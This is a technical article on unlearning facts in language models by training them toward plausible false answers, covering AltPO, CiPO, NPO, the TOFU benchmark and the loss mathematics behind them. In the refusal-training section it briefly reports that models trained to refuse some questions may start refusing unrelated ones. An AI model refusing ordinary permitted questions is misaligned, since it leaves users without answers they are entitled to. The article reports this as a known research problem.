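# Unlearning by Training a Language Model on Made-Up but Plausible Answers

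## What is alternative-answer unlearning?

Alternative-answer unlearning is a way of making a language model forget a fact by training it to answer questions about that fact with plausible false answers. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, AltPO, in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a model had learned that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a fictional author, was a civil engineer and that her mother was unemployed. The researchers had the model write five alternative answers about the parents' occupations, two of them identical. One made the father a florist and the mother a renowned chef. Training then made such alternatives more probable and the original answer less probable. Afterwards, the model said the father was a well-known actor and the mother a military officer. This matched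 none of the five printed alternatives, so in this instance, at least, the model had not simply swapped one memorised answer for another.

### Unlearning and the model it should resemble

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that a chosen part of its training data no longer influences it. Much of the demand comes from privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have businesses erase their personal data. Requests also come from copyright disputes. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) argued in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* that deleting the stored records is not enough once a model has trained on them, because an attacker can sometimes tell from the model alone whether it trained on a given record.

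The forget set is the data whose content should be removed from the model, which here means the questions and answers about Hsiao and any other authors to be forgotten. The retain set is the data whose content the model should keep. A retain-only model is trained without the forget set and is the standard for successful forgetting.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state this standard formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the rest of D. Training involves chance, so training on R yields a distribution of possible models and not a single one. Unlearning is exact when the models it produces follow that same distribution. It is approximate, within a tolerance τ, when

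Dist(unlearned models, models trained on R) ≤ τ.

Dist can be any sensible measure of distance, either between the models' weights or between their outputs.

A model can meet this standard and still answer some forget-set questions correctly. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed 100 images of one class from an image classifier's training data and trained a new network on the rest. The new network still classified about four in five of the removed images correctly, because it was trained on many similar ones. An unlearning method that raised the error on those images to 100% would have gone too far. A retain-only language model will also sometimes guess correctly, for example by answering that someone's father is a civil engineer.

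The obvious way to get a retain-only model is to train one from scratch, but for a large language model this usually takes far too much compute. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) puts the original training of Llama-2-7B, Meta's open seven-billion-parameter model, at over 184,000 GPU-hours, and its own unlearning run at about one. Deletion requests also tend to arrive separately, each covering a tiny fraction of the data, so a developer who retrained for every request would be retraining constantly. Researchers therefore commonly require that the computation needed for unlearning grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set.

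The expense causes a second difficulty. Without a retain-only model, nobody can check directly whether an unlearned model resembles one.

### TOFU, a test bed of invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by inventing the people that the model must forget. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote them from attributes that the researchers supplied, such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' professions. In a trial with 50 authors and a looser prompt, GPT-4 placed most births between 1970 and 1980 and often used "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers" in book titles. Such patterns would have let knowledge from GPT-4's training leak into the test, so the researchers fixed the attributes in advance and drew words for the titles from a catalogue of real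 books.

In a TOFU experiment, a researcher first fine-tunes a pretrained model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. In tests by Maini and colleagues, this raised Llama-2-7B's word overlap with the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The researcher then tries to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which is 2, 10 or 20 people with 20 questions about each. The other authors form the retain set. The researcher also uses two more sets of questions to check for damage to less closely related knowledge. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives their sizes as 100 questions about real authors and 117 about general world facts.

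Because the authors are invented, no pretraining text mentions them, and the model learns about them only from the 4,000 pairs. To build a retain-only model for the 10% split, a researcher fine-tunes the same pretrained model on the other 3,600 pairs. This is quick, and Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics cards. To do the same for a real person, a researcher would have to find every document that mentions them among trillions of words and then repeat the pretraining. RWKU, a benchmark that asks models to forget 200 real public figures, has no retain-only model, so Yoon and colleagues describe it as a test of suppressed knowledge rather than of unlearning in the strict sense. On TOFU, researchers can compare the unlearned model directly with the retain-only model, and the benchmark's main score, forget quality, is a statistical test of how similar they are.

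Maini and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this convenient setup. TOFU tests the removal of facts that a model learned in a brief fine-tuning, and success there may not carry over to facts that recur throughout its pretraining data. They argue that the people most likely to demand deletion are private individuals who appear in only a few documents, perhaps a single Wikipedia article, and that invented authors imitate this situation reasonably well. This argument is fair for privacy requests but weaker for copyright, where the text in question may be very widely copied.

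TOFU is still heavily used. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and the experiments in *ICCU* (2026) use its original three splits.

### Three families of method

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main unlearning methods into three families by how they handle the unwanted answer. Suppression only lowers the unwanted answer's probability. Refusal training teaches the model to decline to answer. Alternative-answer training, which the paper calls counterfactual tuning, teaches it to give a false answer instead. The table shows what each tends to produce when a user asks what Hsiao's father does for a living.

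| Family | What training does | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Makes "civil engineer" less probable | Unpredictable, and often broken text |
| Refusal training | Makes a stock phrase more probable | "I don't have that information." |
| Alternative-answer training | Makes invented occupations more probable | "Her father was a well-known actor" |

The refusal in the table is one of about a hundred stock phrases that Maini and colleagues wrote as training targets. It is the intended reply, but models do not always produce it. Mekala and colleagues found that refusal training on TOFU could also lead to nonsense output.

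The case for alternative answers starts with the problems of suppressing the original ones. The simplest suppression method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Eldan and Russinovich found that this worked badly and used two examples to explain why. If the text to forget contains "Harry Potter's two best friends are Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger", penalizing "Ron" takes many steps to have any effect, because the model is nearly certain of it. When "Ron" does become less likely, "Hermione" becomes the top prediction, so the model still has the knowledge. If a character introduces himself with "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing "Harry" does little to remove knowledge of the novels and instead damages the model's understanding of the words "my name is". Most words in any passage follow from general knowledge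 of the language, so reversed training damages that knowledge along with the knowledge it is meant to remove.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made suppression much more stable. Their method, NPO, pushes less against an answer once its probability has dropped, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing until the model collapses. But NPO only trains the model to avoid its old answers to forget-set questions, without supplying new ones, and Mekala and colleagues blame this for the nonsense they saw in the model's replies.

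Refusal training does give the model a replacement answer, but according to Mekala and colleagues, its weakness is that this answer has nothing to do with the question. A model fine-tuned on TOFU answers in full, detailed sentences about a named author. Training it to say "I'm not sure" instead requires a more drastic change to the weights, which does more harm. Training it to give an invented occupation in the same kind of sentence should require a smaller change. This plausibly explains why refusal training is unstable on TOFU, but it is an explanation after the fact, since the researchers compared the resulting models and did not measure how far the weights moved. Ye and colleagues mention the more familiar problem that a model trained to refuse some questions may start refusing unrelated ones.

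Refusal also fits poorly with the retain-only standard. A model trained on 180 other authors has learned to answer questions about parents' occupations with confidence, so it will probably make up an answer about Hsiao, who wasn't in its training data. A model that refuses is therefore easy to tell apart from the retain-only model, unlike one that answers "actor." This argument shows that made-up answers fit the definition of unlearning, but not that anyone is better off receiving them.

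The families overlap. Zhang and colleagues regarded training on replacement text as complementary to their own method, and AltPO combines the two by making the old answer less likely and the new ones more likely. Other methods in the alternative-answer family only make the new answers more likely. Ye and colleagues report that researchers' attention has lately shifted toward this family, but they have reservations because it damaged unrelated knowledge more than its rivals did in their own tests.

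Yoon and colleagues would call training on replacement answers knowledge editing rather than unlearning, arguing that it overwrites what a model says without removing the influence of the forget set. They would also rename suppression and refusal training. Their warning against loose claims is useful, particularly when a study has no retain-only model for comparison. But their formal definition depends only on the resulting model, not on how it was trained. If training on false answers produced a model within the tolerance τ of a retain-only one, it would count as approximate unlearning under that definition. Whether any such method comes that close has to be measured.

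### From wrong labels to wrong answers

Unlearning by training on false information was first used in image classifiers, before language models. Graves and colleagues took the images that a network should forget, gave each a randomly chosen incorrect label, and trained the network briefly on the altered data to obscure what it had learned about them. The procedure took little compute, and they reported that very few training iterations were enough.

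Golatkar and colleagues had already tried random labels as a baseline for their own method and found problems with them. When the target was a whole class of images, the relabelled network misclassified about 88% of them, close to the 100% for a network retrained without the class. But it relearned the class very quickly, which suggests that most of the information had stayed in the weights. Its predictions on the forgotten images also clustered around chance, unlike the retrained network's, and an attacker could have used this difference to identify those images. A network that has never seen an image gives whatever answer the image most resembles rather than guessing at random, so a false target has to be plausible.

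In later work on images, *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) fine-tunes a classifier on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered copies of the images to be forgotten that the network misclassifies. Because the network already makes these errors, training on them changes its behaviour near those images and mostly preserves it elsewhere. Mekala and colleagues make much the same argument for using plausible answers instead of stock refusals.

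Eldan and Russinovich brought believable targets to language models in 2023, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in the Harry Potter books they asked what a model that had never read them would have predicted. They approximated the answer in four steps:

1. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books and proposed a generic substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom".
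2. The original model read the text with the substitutes in place and gave every possible next token a score, b.
3. A copy of the model with extra training on the books read the original text and gave its own scores, r. Tokens that scored higher here were probably specific to Harry Potter, so the researchers marked them down: new score = b − α · max(0, r − b), with α set to 5.
4. They fine-tuned the original model on the real text, with the top-scoring generic token as the target at each position.

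The method needed about 150 training steps. In the published example, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero within 120 steps, and the model began to name a talking cat and a dragon as Harry's best friends. However, it still correctly completed a sentence about the wizards' insult for people of non-magical parentage, and Maini and colleagues cite later work that found the method had not removed the books completely.

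Substituting single tokens also made the training text inconsistent. If "Harry" becomes "Jon" in one place but not in another, the model learns from sentences in which a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon, and the researchers needed special rules to limit this. AltPO, which followed in 2024, doesn't use a dictionary. Instead, a language model reads the question and the true answer and writes several complete false answers, each of which can be internally consistent. Jin and colleagues, who created RWKU, tried a similar approach on real public figures the same year.

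## How are the alternative answers made?

Ideally, an alternative answer is the one a retain-only model would have given, and on TOFU researchers can read such a model's actual answers. *GUARD* (2025) gives an example about Rajeev Majumdar, another of the invented authors. When asked how Majumdar's background influenced his writing, the fully trained model mentioned Bangladesh and his contemporary romance novels. A retain-only model, which had no information about him, answered that he grew up with a marine biologist and a psychiatrist and wrote about nature and the human psyche.

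A retain-only model would produce the best alternatives, but a developer who had one wouldn't need unlearning, so researchers have to get them elsewhere. An alternative must fit the question, because an answer about something else would share the weakness of a stock refusal. It must also differ from the true answer. It should match the model's usual style and length, so that training changes little besides the facts. Finally, it should give no hint of the true answer, though hints are hard to avoid.

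In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger define removal in a way that makes this last condition precise. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the correct answer had been different, the final weights would then look the same, apart from the element of chance in training. Deeb and Roger's example is a question with two possible answers, whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The only available alternative is 1949, so anyone who knows that the developer trained on a false answer can work out the true one.

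A false alternative reveals much less about the true answer as the number of possible answers grows. Suppose a question has k equally likely answers and the writer picks one of the k − 1 false ones at random. The alternative then reveals log₂(k / (k − 1)) bits about the true answer. With two possible answers, that is one bit, which is enough to identify the true one. With a hundred possible occupations, it is about 0.014 bits.

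Open questions therefore suit the method better than yes-or-no questions, and TOFU has some of both. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) quotes a yes-or-no question that asks whether Hina Ameen, given her expertise in geology, holds any formal teaching positions. The model originally answered yes, at the University of Karachi. A plain "no" would reveal that the original answer was yes, so naming a different university would hide it better. But no alternative that fits the question can hide her expertise in geology, because the question mentions it.

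### AltPO's prompt and what came out of it

Mekala and colleagues wrote a short prompt for AltPO that contains the question, the true answer and a single instruction to rewrite the answer using "alternate plausible facts that change answer details". The model then continues the text after the label "Alternate Answer:". By default, this is the model that will later undergo unlearning, a Llama-2-7B chat model fine-tuned on TOFU.

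Mekala and colleagues drew five alternatives for each question. They wanted several because a model trained on only one tends to repeat it with confidence. The 10% split of TOFU has 400 questions to forget, so this procedure yields 2,000 alternatives. They sampled at a temperature T of 1.0, which controls how random the sampling is. The model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the sampler picks token i with probability proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). At T = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. As T approaches zero, the sampler picks only the highest-scoring token, so all five answers would be the same.

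They also tried putting worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), but dropped them because they biased the alternatives. They give no figures for this, but a sample answer in which somebody's father is a lawyer, for example, would probably lead to more lawyers in the alternatives. Leaving out the examples also has a drawback, since nothing then steers the model away from its default choices. Maini and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-4, which often used "echoes" and "whispers".

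The published samples show some of the same repetition. For the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, the five alternatives were:

| Alternative | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Florist | Renowned chef |
| 2 | Renowned chef | Leading scientist |
| 3 | Renowned chef | Leading scientist |
| 4 | Dentist | Well-respected financial advisor |
| 5 | Renowned audiologist | Veterinarian |

Alternatives 2 and 3 are identical, a chef appears in three of the five, and the word "renowned" appears in four. The duplicate isn't necessarily a mistake, since sampling returns likely answers more often than unlikely ones, but it gives the chef and the scientist twice the weight of any other couple in training. These samples do well on the other conditions. *Cascade* (2026) reproduces the true answer from TOFU, and neither of the true answer's details appears in any of the five.

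The samples for Majumdar are worse. The question was how his parents' professions had influenced his work, and four of the five alternatives combine visual art and literature, usually with a painter father and a mother who writes. Mekala and colleagues do not print the true answer, so readers can't tell whether the model invented the painter and the writer or copied them from the prompt.

The fifth alternative does not answer the question, because it does not mention the parents' professions. It states that Majumdar was born in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and brought up in Mumbai, and it attributes his romance writing to this multicultural background. Bangladesh, romance and the word "multicultural" all appear in the answer about his background that both *GUARD* and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* quote. The alternative therefore repeats true details about a man the model is supposed to forget, and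 training on it would make those details more probable.

The researchers chose the ten published samples as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are among all 2,000. Mekala and colleagues acknowledge that a model which follows instructions poorly may reveal the original information in its alternatives, but they describe no step for removing duplicates or leaks before training.

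The alternative answers also differ from the retain-only standard in a way that filtering would not fix. A retain-only model will sometimes guess correctly, while a model told to change the facts should never give the correct answer. This difference hardly matters for a question about an obscure award, but it matters a great deal for one about an author's gender.

### CiPO's stricter prompt

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) adapts the idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its method also begins by showing the model a question with its true answer and asking for a false one, but with many more conditions.

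| Aim | AltPO's instruction | CiPO's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the question | Use plausible facts | Give a plausible response to the question |
| Differ from the truth | Change "answer details" | Change all the facts and make the answer completely different |
| Avoid hints | None | Do not mention or hint at the original answer |
| Match the original's form | Write another version of the answer | Be no longer than the original |
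| Conceal the invention | None | Do not mention that the answer is counterfactual |

Several of these conditions address weaknesses in AltPO's samples. A model told to change "answer details" can alter one detail and keep the rest, as may have happened with Majumdar. The limit on length helps because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long alternative tends to start with a lower probability than a short original. CiPO's prompt is weaker on style, which it leaves to the model. Neither prompt can make the alternatives for one author consistent with each other, because the model works on one question at a time.

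A model given stricter rules may still break them. In a sample that Li and colleagues print, the true answer is that Kalkidan Abera "has been honored with the esteemed International Health Literature Award", and the model's alternative is that Abera "has been recognized with the prestigious African Union Prize for Literature". The alternative is plausible and in the same style, but it is one word longer than the original, which is against the rules, and it still has Abera winning a literature prize. That overlap is hard to avoid because the question asks which award an author has won, so the instruction to make the answer "completely different" conflicts with the need to fit the question.

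False answers that closely resemble the originals make training gentler, but they can also weaken the training signal. Li and colleagues found that their false and true examples were so similar in structure that training the model to prefer one over the other had little effect at first. They solved this by training directly on the false examples for a few passes before introducing the comparison.

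### Which model should write them?

AltPO and CiPO both use the model being unlearned to generate the alternative answers. Mekala and colleagues hypothesized that a model prompted for plausible alternatives will behave much like a retain-only model. Li and colleagues also favor this approach because the answers match the model's own style and vocabulary, which should make training more stable, and because no outside model can contaminate the data or pull the unlearned model in an unwanted direction.

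The RWKU benchmark names the public figures to forget but supplies no list of facts about them to train on, which leaves little choice in how to make the alternative answers. According to Mekala and colleagues, one method that Jin and colleagues tested on RWKU had the model write both what it knew about a person and an alternative to it.

The drawback of self-generation is that the model still has the information it is meant to forget, and can reveal it in the answers it writes. This happens in one of Li and colleagues' examples. Asked to name a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992, whom TOFU calls Wei-Jun Chen, the model invented the name Shun-Lin Kao. In its supporting reasoning, it credited Kao with a book called "The Immutable Laws of Engineering Leadership". According to *Cascade*, TOFU attributes a book with that title, subtitled "A Blueprint", to Hsiao Yun-Hwa.

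The model had taken a book title from its TOFU training and attached it to a made-up person. If Hsiao is among the authors to forget, training on this text strengthens the model's memory of her book. If she is among the authors to keep, it teaches the model to credit her book to someone else. Comparing each alternative with the true answer to the same question would miss this problem, because the title comes from questions about a different author.

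A model that never trained on the forget set cannot leak in this way. Mekala and colleagues call such a model ideal for writing the alternatives, and they tested one, the original Llama-2-7B without TOFU fine-tuning. The next table compares the results on the 10% split. Model utility is TOFU's combined score for knowledge outside the forget set. The last row is the share of replies about forgotten authors that an AI judge found sensible and consistent with the question.

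| Score after unlearning | Model wrote its own alternatives | Base model wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Sensible replies | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The gap in forget quality means little, since AltPO's own score varied by about 0.10 between runs. The other two scores slightly favour the base model. This is only one experiment, but it is evidence against the claim that alternatives must come from the model itself to match its style. A likely reason is that AltPO's prompt includes the true answer, which any competent model can use as a template. Li and colleagues removed several parts of their method one at a time to test them, but they did not test alternatives generated by a different model, so they support self-generation only with argument.

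The base model is an imperfect safeguard. If it received the same prompt, it could have copied parts of the true answer in that prompt, though it could not have added other facts about the author. TOFU also has a base model that hasn't seen the facts only because the model learns them in fine-tuning. When a model learned about a real person in pretraining, there may be no earlier version without that knowledge. Another developer's model doesn't help if it learned from the same web pages.

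The remaining option is to have a stronger outside model, such as GPT-4, write the answers. Mekala and colleagues allow for outside models but tested only the base model. A stronger model should be better at following a long list of conditions like CiPO's, and it may have no knowledge of invented or little-known people to leak. This second advantage is fading for TOFU, because its questions have been public since 2024 and, as Mekala and colleagues point out, many recent open models were trained on openly available question sets.

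Li and colleagues' worry about style matters less on TOFU than it might elsewhere, because GPT-4 wrote the true answers and the fine-tuned model has already learned to imitate them. Privacy is a more serious objection in real use. To get an alternative answer from a commercial model, a developer would have to send another company the private fact that the person concerned had asked to have erased.

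### The perturbed answers supplied with TOFU

TOFU comes with false answers that a strong outside model has already written. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase of the true answer and five perturbed answers, with instructions to keep the general template of the text but make it factually wrong. Their example is a question about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro writes:

| Version | Text |
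|---|---|
| Original | Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction. |
| Paraphrase | Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction. |
| Perturbed | Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance. |

The perturbed answer deliberately follows the wording of the paraphrase rather than the original. A fine-tuned model gives the original wording an inflated probability because it trained on those exact words, so it is fairer to compare two sentences that are both new to the model and differ only in the genre. If the model still assigns a higher probability to historical fiction than to romance, it probably retains the fact.

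Perturbed answers differ from AltPO's alternatives because they are made for measuring knowledge, which requires holding everything except the fact constant. AltPO's sampling lets the whole sentence vary, so one alternative describes Hsiao's parents as "both professionals" before naming their jobs, while another names the jobs immediately. The tight template of perturbed answers also has some advantages for training. It guarantees a good match in style and length, and it leaves little room for digressions like the mention of Bangladesh in an answer about Majumdar's parents. Perturbed answers are also fixed and public, so two research groups can train on identical data, whereas AltPO's alternatives change with every run.

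Their main disadvantage as training targets is that TOFU also uses them for evaluation. Its truth ratio depends on the probabilities that a model gives to these sentences, and training on them raises those probabilities directly.

### Wrong options from multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests already include false answers, so these don't have to be generated. Deeb and Roger used them in a method they call Random Incorrect Answer, which turns every wrong option into a plain statement and trains the model on those statements. For example, the options for the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain are 1975, 1978, 1971 and 1973. The correct year is 1975, so each of the other three years becomes a false statement.

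When the questions come from a multiple-choice test, the wrong options can serve as the alternative answers. They tend to be plausible, of the right type and about the right length, because they have to tempt people who don't know the answer. Using them also extends the method beyond questions about invented authors. Deeb and Roger applied it to historical dates, general academic knowledge, questions about hazardous biology and computer security, and randomly generated birthdays.

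The weak point of the alternative answers is that they can hint at the correct one. The false years for Juan Carlos's accession all lie within four years of the true one, so a model trained on them would still place it in the 1970s. This may be acceptable, since a model without the exact date could often guess the decade from general knowledge. A question about an electrical instrument is harder to excuse. The correct resistance is "high", and the wrong options are "low", "very low" and "almost zero". All three are too low, so a reader who learned that they were false would know the answer.

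More generally, training on all three wrong options of a four-option question leaves the true answer as the only option not used. An attacker who has a copy of the test could look for the option that the model now avoids.

A wrong option can be a true statement. One of the security questions is about the downsides of using Metasploit, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems. The correct option is its high detection rate, and a wrong one is that it is a publicly accessible framework. Metasploit is publicly accessible, but that answers the question less well. Test writers often include true statements of this kind, so a developer who trains on wrong options will sometimes teach the model something true.

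## How is the model trained toward them?

Training changes a model's weights in small steps that lower a number called the loss. Mekala and colleagues compared several losses that use alternative answers, and AltPO's is easiest to understand when built up from ordinary training. The formulas use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | A question from the forget set |
| y | The old answer to x |
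| a | An alternative answer to x |
| x′, y′ | A question and answer from the retain set |
| p₀ | The starting model, which stays fixed |
| p | The model in training, at first identical to p₀ |
| σ(t) | The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises from 0 to 1 |
| β | A positive constant that sets how soon the training pressure fades |
| w | The weight of the retain set in the loss |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. An answer that gains one nat becomes about 2.7 times as likely, and one that gains 20 nats becomes nearly half a billion times as likely. Changes this large are normal for full sentences, because a 30-token answer gains 20 nats if each token becomes about twice as likely.

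### Ordinary training, with and without a penalty

The simplest option is to treat the alternatives as ordinary training text. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood,

NLL(a | x) = −log p(a | x),

which falls as the answer becomes more likely. Mekala and colleagues averaged it over the alternatives to each question and called the result AltNLL-pos:

L = E[NLL(a | x)],

where E is the average over alternatives.

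The old answer does not appear in this formula. Its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, and this effect is weak at first. Suppose an alternative's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, a gain of about 21 nats in log probability. The loss drops sharply, but the old answer's probability need only fall by 0.001.

A second loss, AltNLL, therefore adds a penalty for the old answer:

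L = E[NLL(a | x)] − NLL(y | x).

The new term is gradient ascent on the old answer. It has no lower limit because the old answer's log-probability can fall indefinitely, whereas an alternative's cannot rise above zero. The optimizer can therefore keep reducing the loss by making the old answer less likely, long after the model has stopped giving it.

Gradient ascent also pushes too weakly at first and too strongly later. If a token has probability q, the derivative of log q with respect to the token's score is 1 − q, so the push is weak when the model is nearly certain of the token. This fits Eldan and Russinovich's complaint that penalizing "Ron" took many steps to have any effect. As the token becomes unlikely, the push approaches full strength and stays there. Zhang and colleagues show the same thing in a toy classifier, where an example the model has already forgotten still contributes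 a gradient of roughly constant size.

### NPO and the starting model

NPO gives the penalty a lower limit by comparing the old answer's present probability with its probability before unlearning:

L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]).

The same loss can take a form without the sigmoid:

L = (2/β) log(1 + [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]^β).

The ratio in square brackets starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the model forgets, so the loss falls from (2/β) ln 2 toward zero. It can't go below zero. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with gradient ascent, whose loss has no lower bound.

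Zhang and colleagues derived NPO by taking DPO and leaving out the preferred answer. AltPO puts a preferred answer back.

### AltPO's loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method for training models on human judgments. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and DPO trains the model to favor the replies they choose. The method assumes that each reply has a score and that people prefer the first with probability σ(first score − second score). It uses β log [p / p₀] as the score, so it doesn't need a separate scoring model.

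Unlearning involves no human judges. The developer simply declares every alternative a winner and the old answer a loser.

Let m be the margin between them:

m = log [p(a | x) / p₀(a | x)] − log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)].

This is the number of nats that the alternative has gained since the start, minus the number that the old answer has gained. If the alternative gains 5 nats and the old answer loses 8, the margin is 13. The DPO loss for the pair, with the scaling that Mekala and colleagues use, is

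L_DPO(a, y | x) = −(2/β) log σ(βm).

AltPO averages this over the alternatives and adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L_AltPO = E[L_DPO(a, y | x)] + w · NLL(y′ | x′).

Anyone implementing the method should take the signs from the original AltPO formula. The version in *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software library for comparing unlearning methods, has a minus sign in front of the alternative's term. Training with that formula would make the alternatives less likely along with the old answer. The minus sign is presumably a misprint, since they describe the model as learning the alternatives.

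When the true answer and an alternative begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel out of the margin. For example, the true answer about Hsiao's parents and one of its alternatives both begin "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are", after which one continues with "distinguished" and the other with "unique". AltPO's forget-set loss therefore does not directly raise or lower the probability of the shared words. By contrast, NPO lowers the probability of every word in the old answer, including words that any fluent reply would need. This may partly explain why NPO's replies break down, in addition to the lack of guidance that Mekala and colleagues blame.

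### Why the push fades

The gradient of the loss shows how hard each training step pushes. For one pair of answers, the derivation takes four steps:

1. Since −log σ(βm) = log(1 + e^(−βm)), the loss is L = (2/β) log(1 + e^(−βm)).
2. Its derivative with respect to the margin is dL/dm = −2e^(−βm) / (1 + e^(−βm)) = −2σ(−βm).
3. The starting model never changes, so the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is ∇m = ∇log p(a | x) − ∇log p(y | x).
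4. By the chain rule, ∇L = −2σ(−βm) · [∇log p(a | x) − ∇log p(y | x)].

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the alternative up and that of the old answer down, both with strength 2σ(−βm). The gradient is the one Rafailov and colleagues give for DPO, multiplied by 2/β. The table shows the loss and the strength for β = 0.1.

| Margin, in nats | Loss | Strength of the push |
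|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

AltNLL has the same expression in square brackets, but its strength is always 1, so it and AltPO begin with identical steps and then diverge. If β were close to zero, AltPO's strength would hardly decrease and it would behave like AltNLL. Zhang and colleagues proved that NPO similarly becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero.

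Fading makes a large difference in long runs. If each step widens the margin in proportion to the strength of the push, the margin eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At β = 0.1, ten times as many steps would add only about 23 nats. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple logistic regression model, where the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but logarithmically under NPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without the fading weight could make a language model degenerate.

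The push fades at a larger margin when β is smaller. Its strength drops to a tenth at a margin of about 2.9/β, which is 29 nats for β = 0.1 and 294 nats for β = 0.01.

The factor 2/β also sets the balance between the forget set and the retain set. Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO loss lacks this factor, so at β = 0.1 its gradient is 20 times smaller. A developer who used a standard DPO implementation with AltPO's retain weight would give the retain set 20 times its intended weight relative to the forget set.

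Fan and colleagues object to measuring an answer's probability relative to the starting model. Suppose that model gives one old answer a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of one in a million. NPO pushes both down with equal force at first, and still does so after each has lost 30 nats, although the second answer was never likely to appear. Weakly memorized answers therefore take up effort that should go to well-memorized ones. Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the starting model and divides the log-probability by the answer's length. They analyzed NPO rather than AltPO, but AltPO's margin uses the same starting model, so the objection probably applies to it too. CiPO avoids this dependence by using an iterative version of SimPO, a relative of DPO that also doesn't use a starting model.

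### The same loss with a less likely alternative

The margin is a difference, and very different changes can produce the same one. Take β = 0.1 again. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 20 ln 2, or about 13.9. Here are two ways that training could go:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the alternative | Gains 20 nats | Loses 10 nats |
| Change in the old answer | Loses 40 nats | Loses 70 nats |
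| Margin | 20 + 40 = 60 | −10 + 70 = 60 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The alternative becomes nearly half a billion times as likely as before training in the first run, and about 22,000 times less likely in the second. The loss is the same in both runs, and the push from training fades equally, so a developer who watched only the loss couldn't tell the runs apart. A low loss means that the old answer has become less likely relative to the alternative, but the alternative itself may still be unlikely.

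This happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in a very simple setting in *Unintentional Unalignment* and called it likelihood displacement. They gave a model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and used DPO to make it prefer one single-word reply to another. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, which is harmless.

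Their explanation is that the model represents similar answers in similar ways, so pushing one down drags the other down with it. They measure the similarity of two answers with a score,

CHES = ⟨A, Y⟩ − ‖A‖²,

where A is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, Y is the same sum for the rejected answer, and ⟨A, Y⟩ is their dot product. The higher the score, the more the pair tends to contribute to displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity as an important cause, and reports that the average log-likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers fell over its test set.

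This is a problem for alternative-answer training, which deliberately makes the preferred answer resemble the rejected one. Li and colleagues address it in CiPO by training the model directly on the false answers before comparing them with the true ones. This should help because it raises the false answers' probability first. AltPO has no such stage, and its retain term helps preserve other answers, not the false ones.

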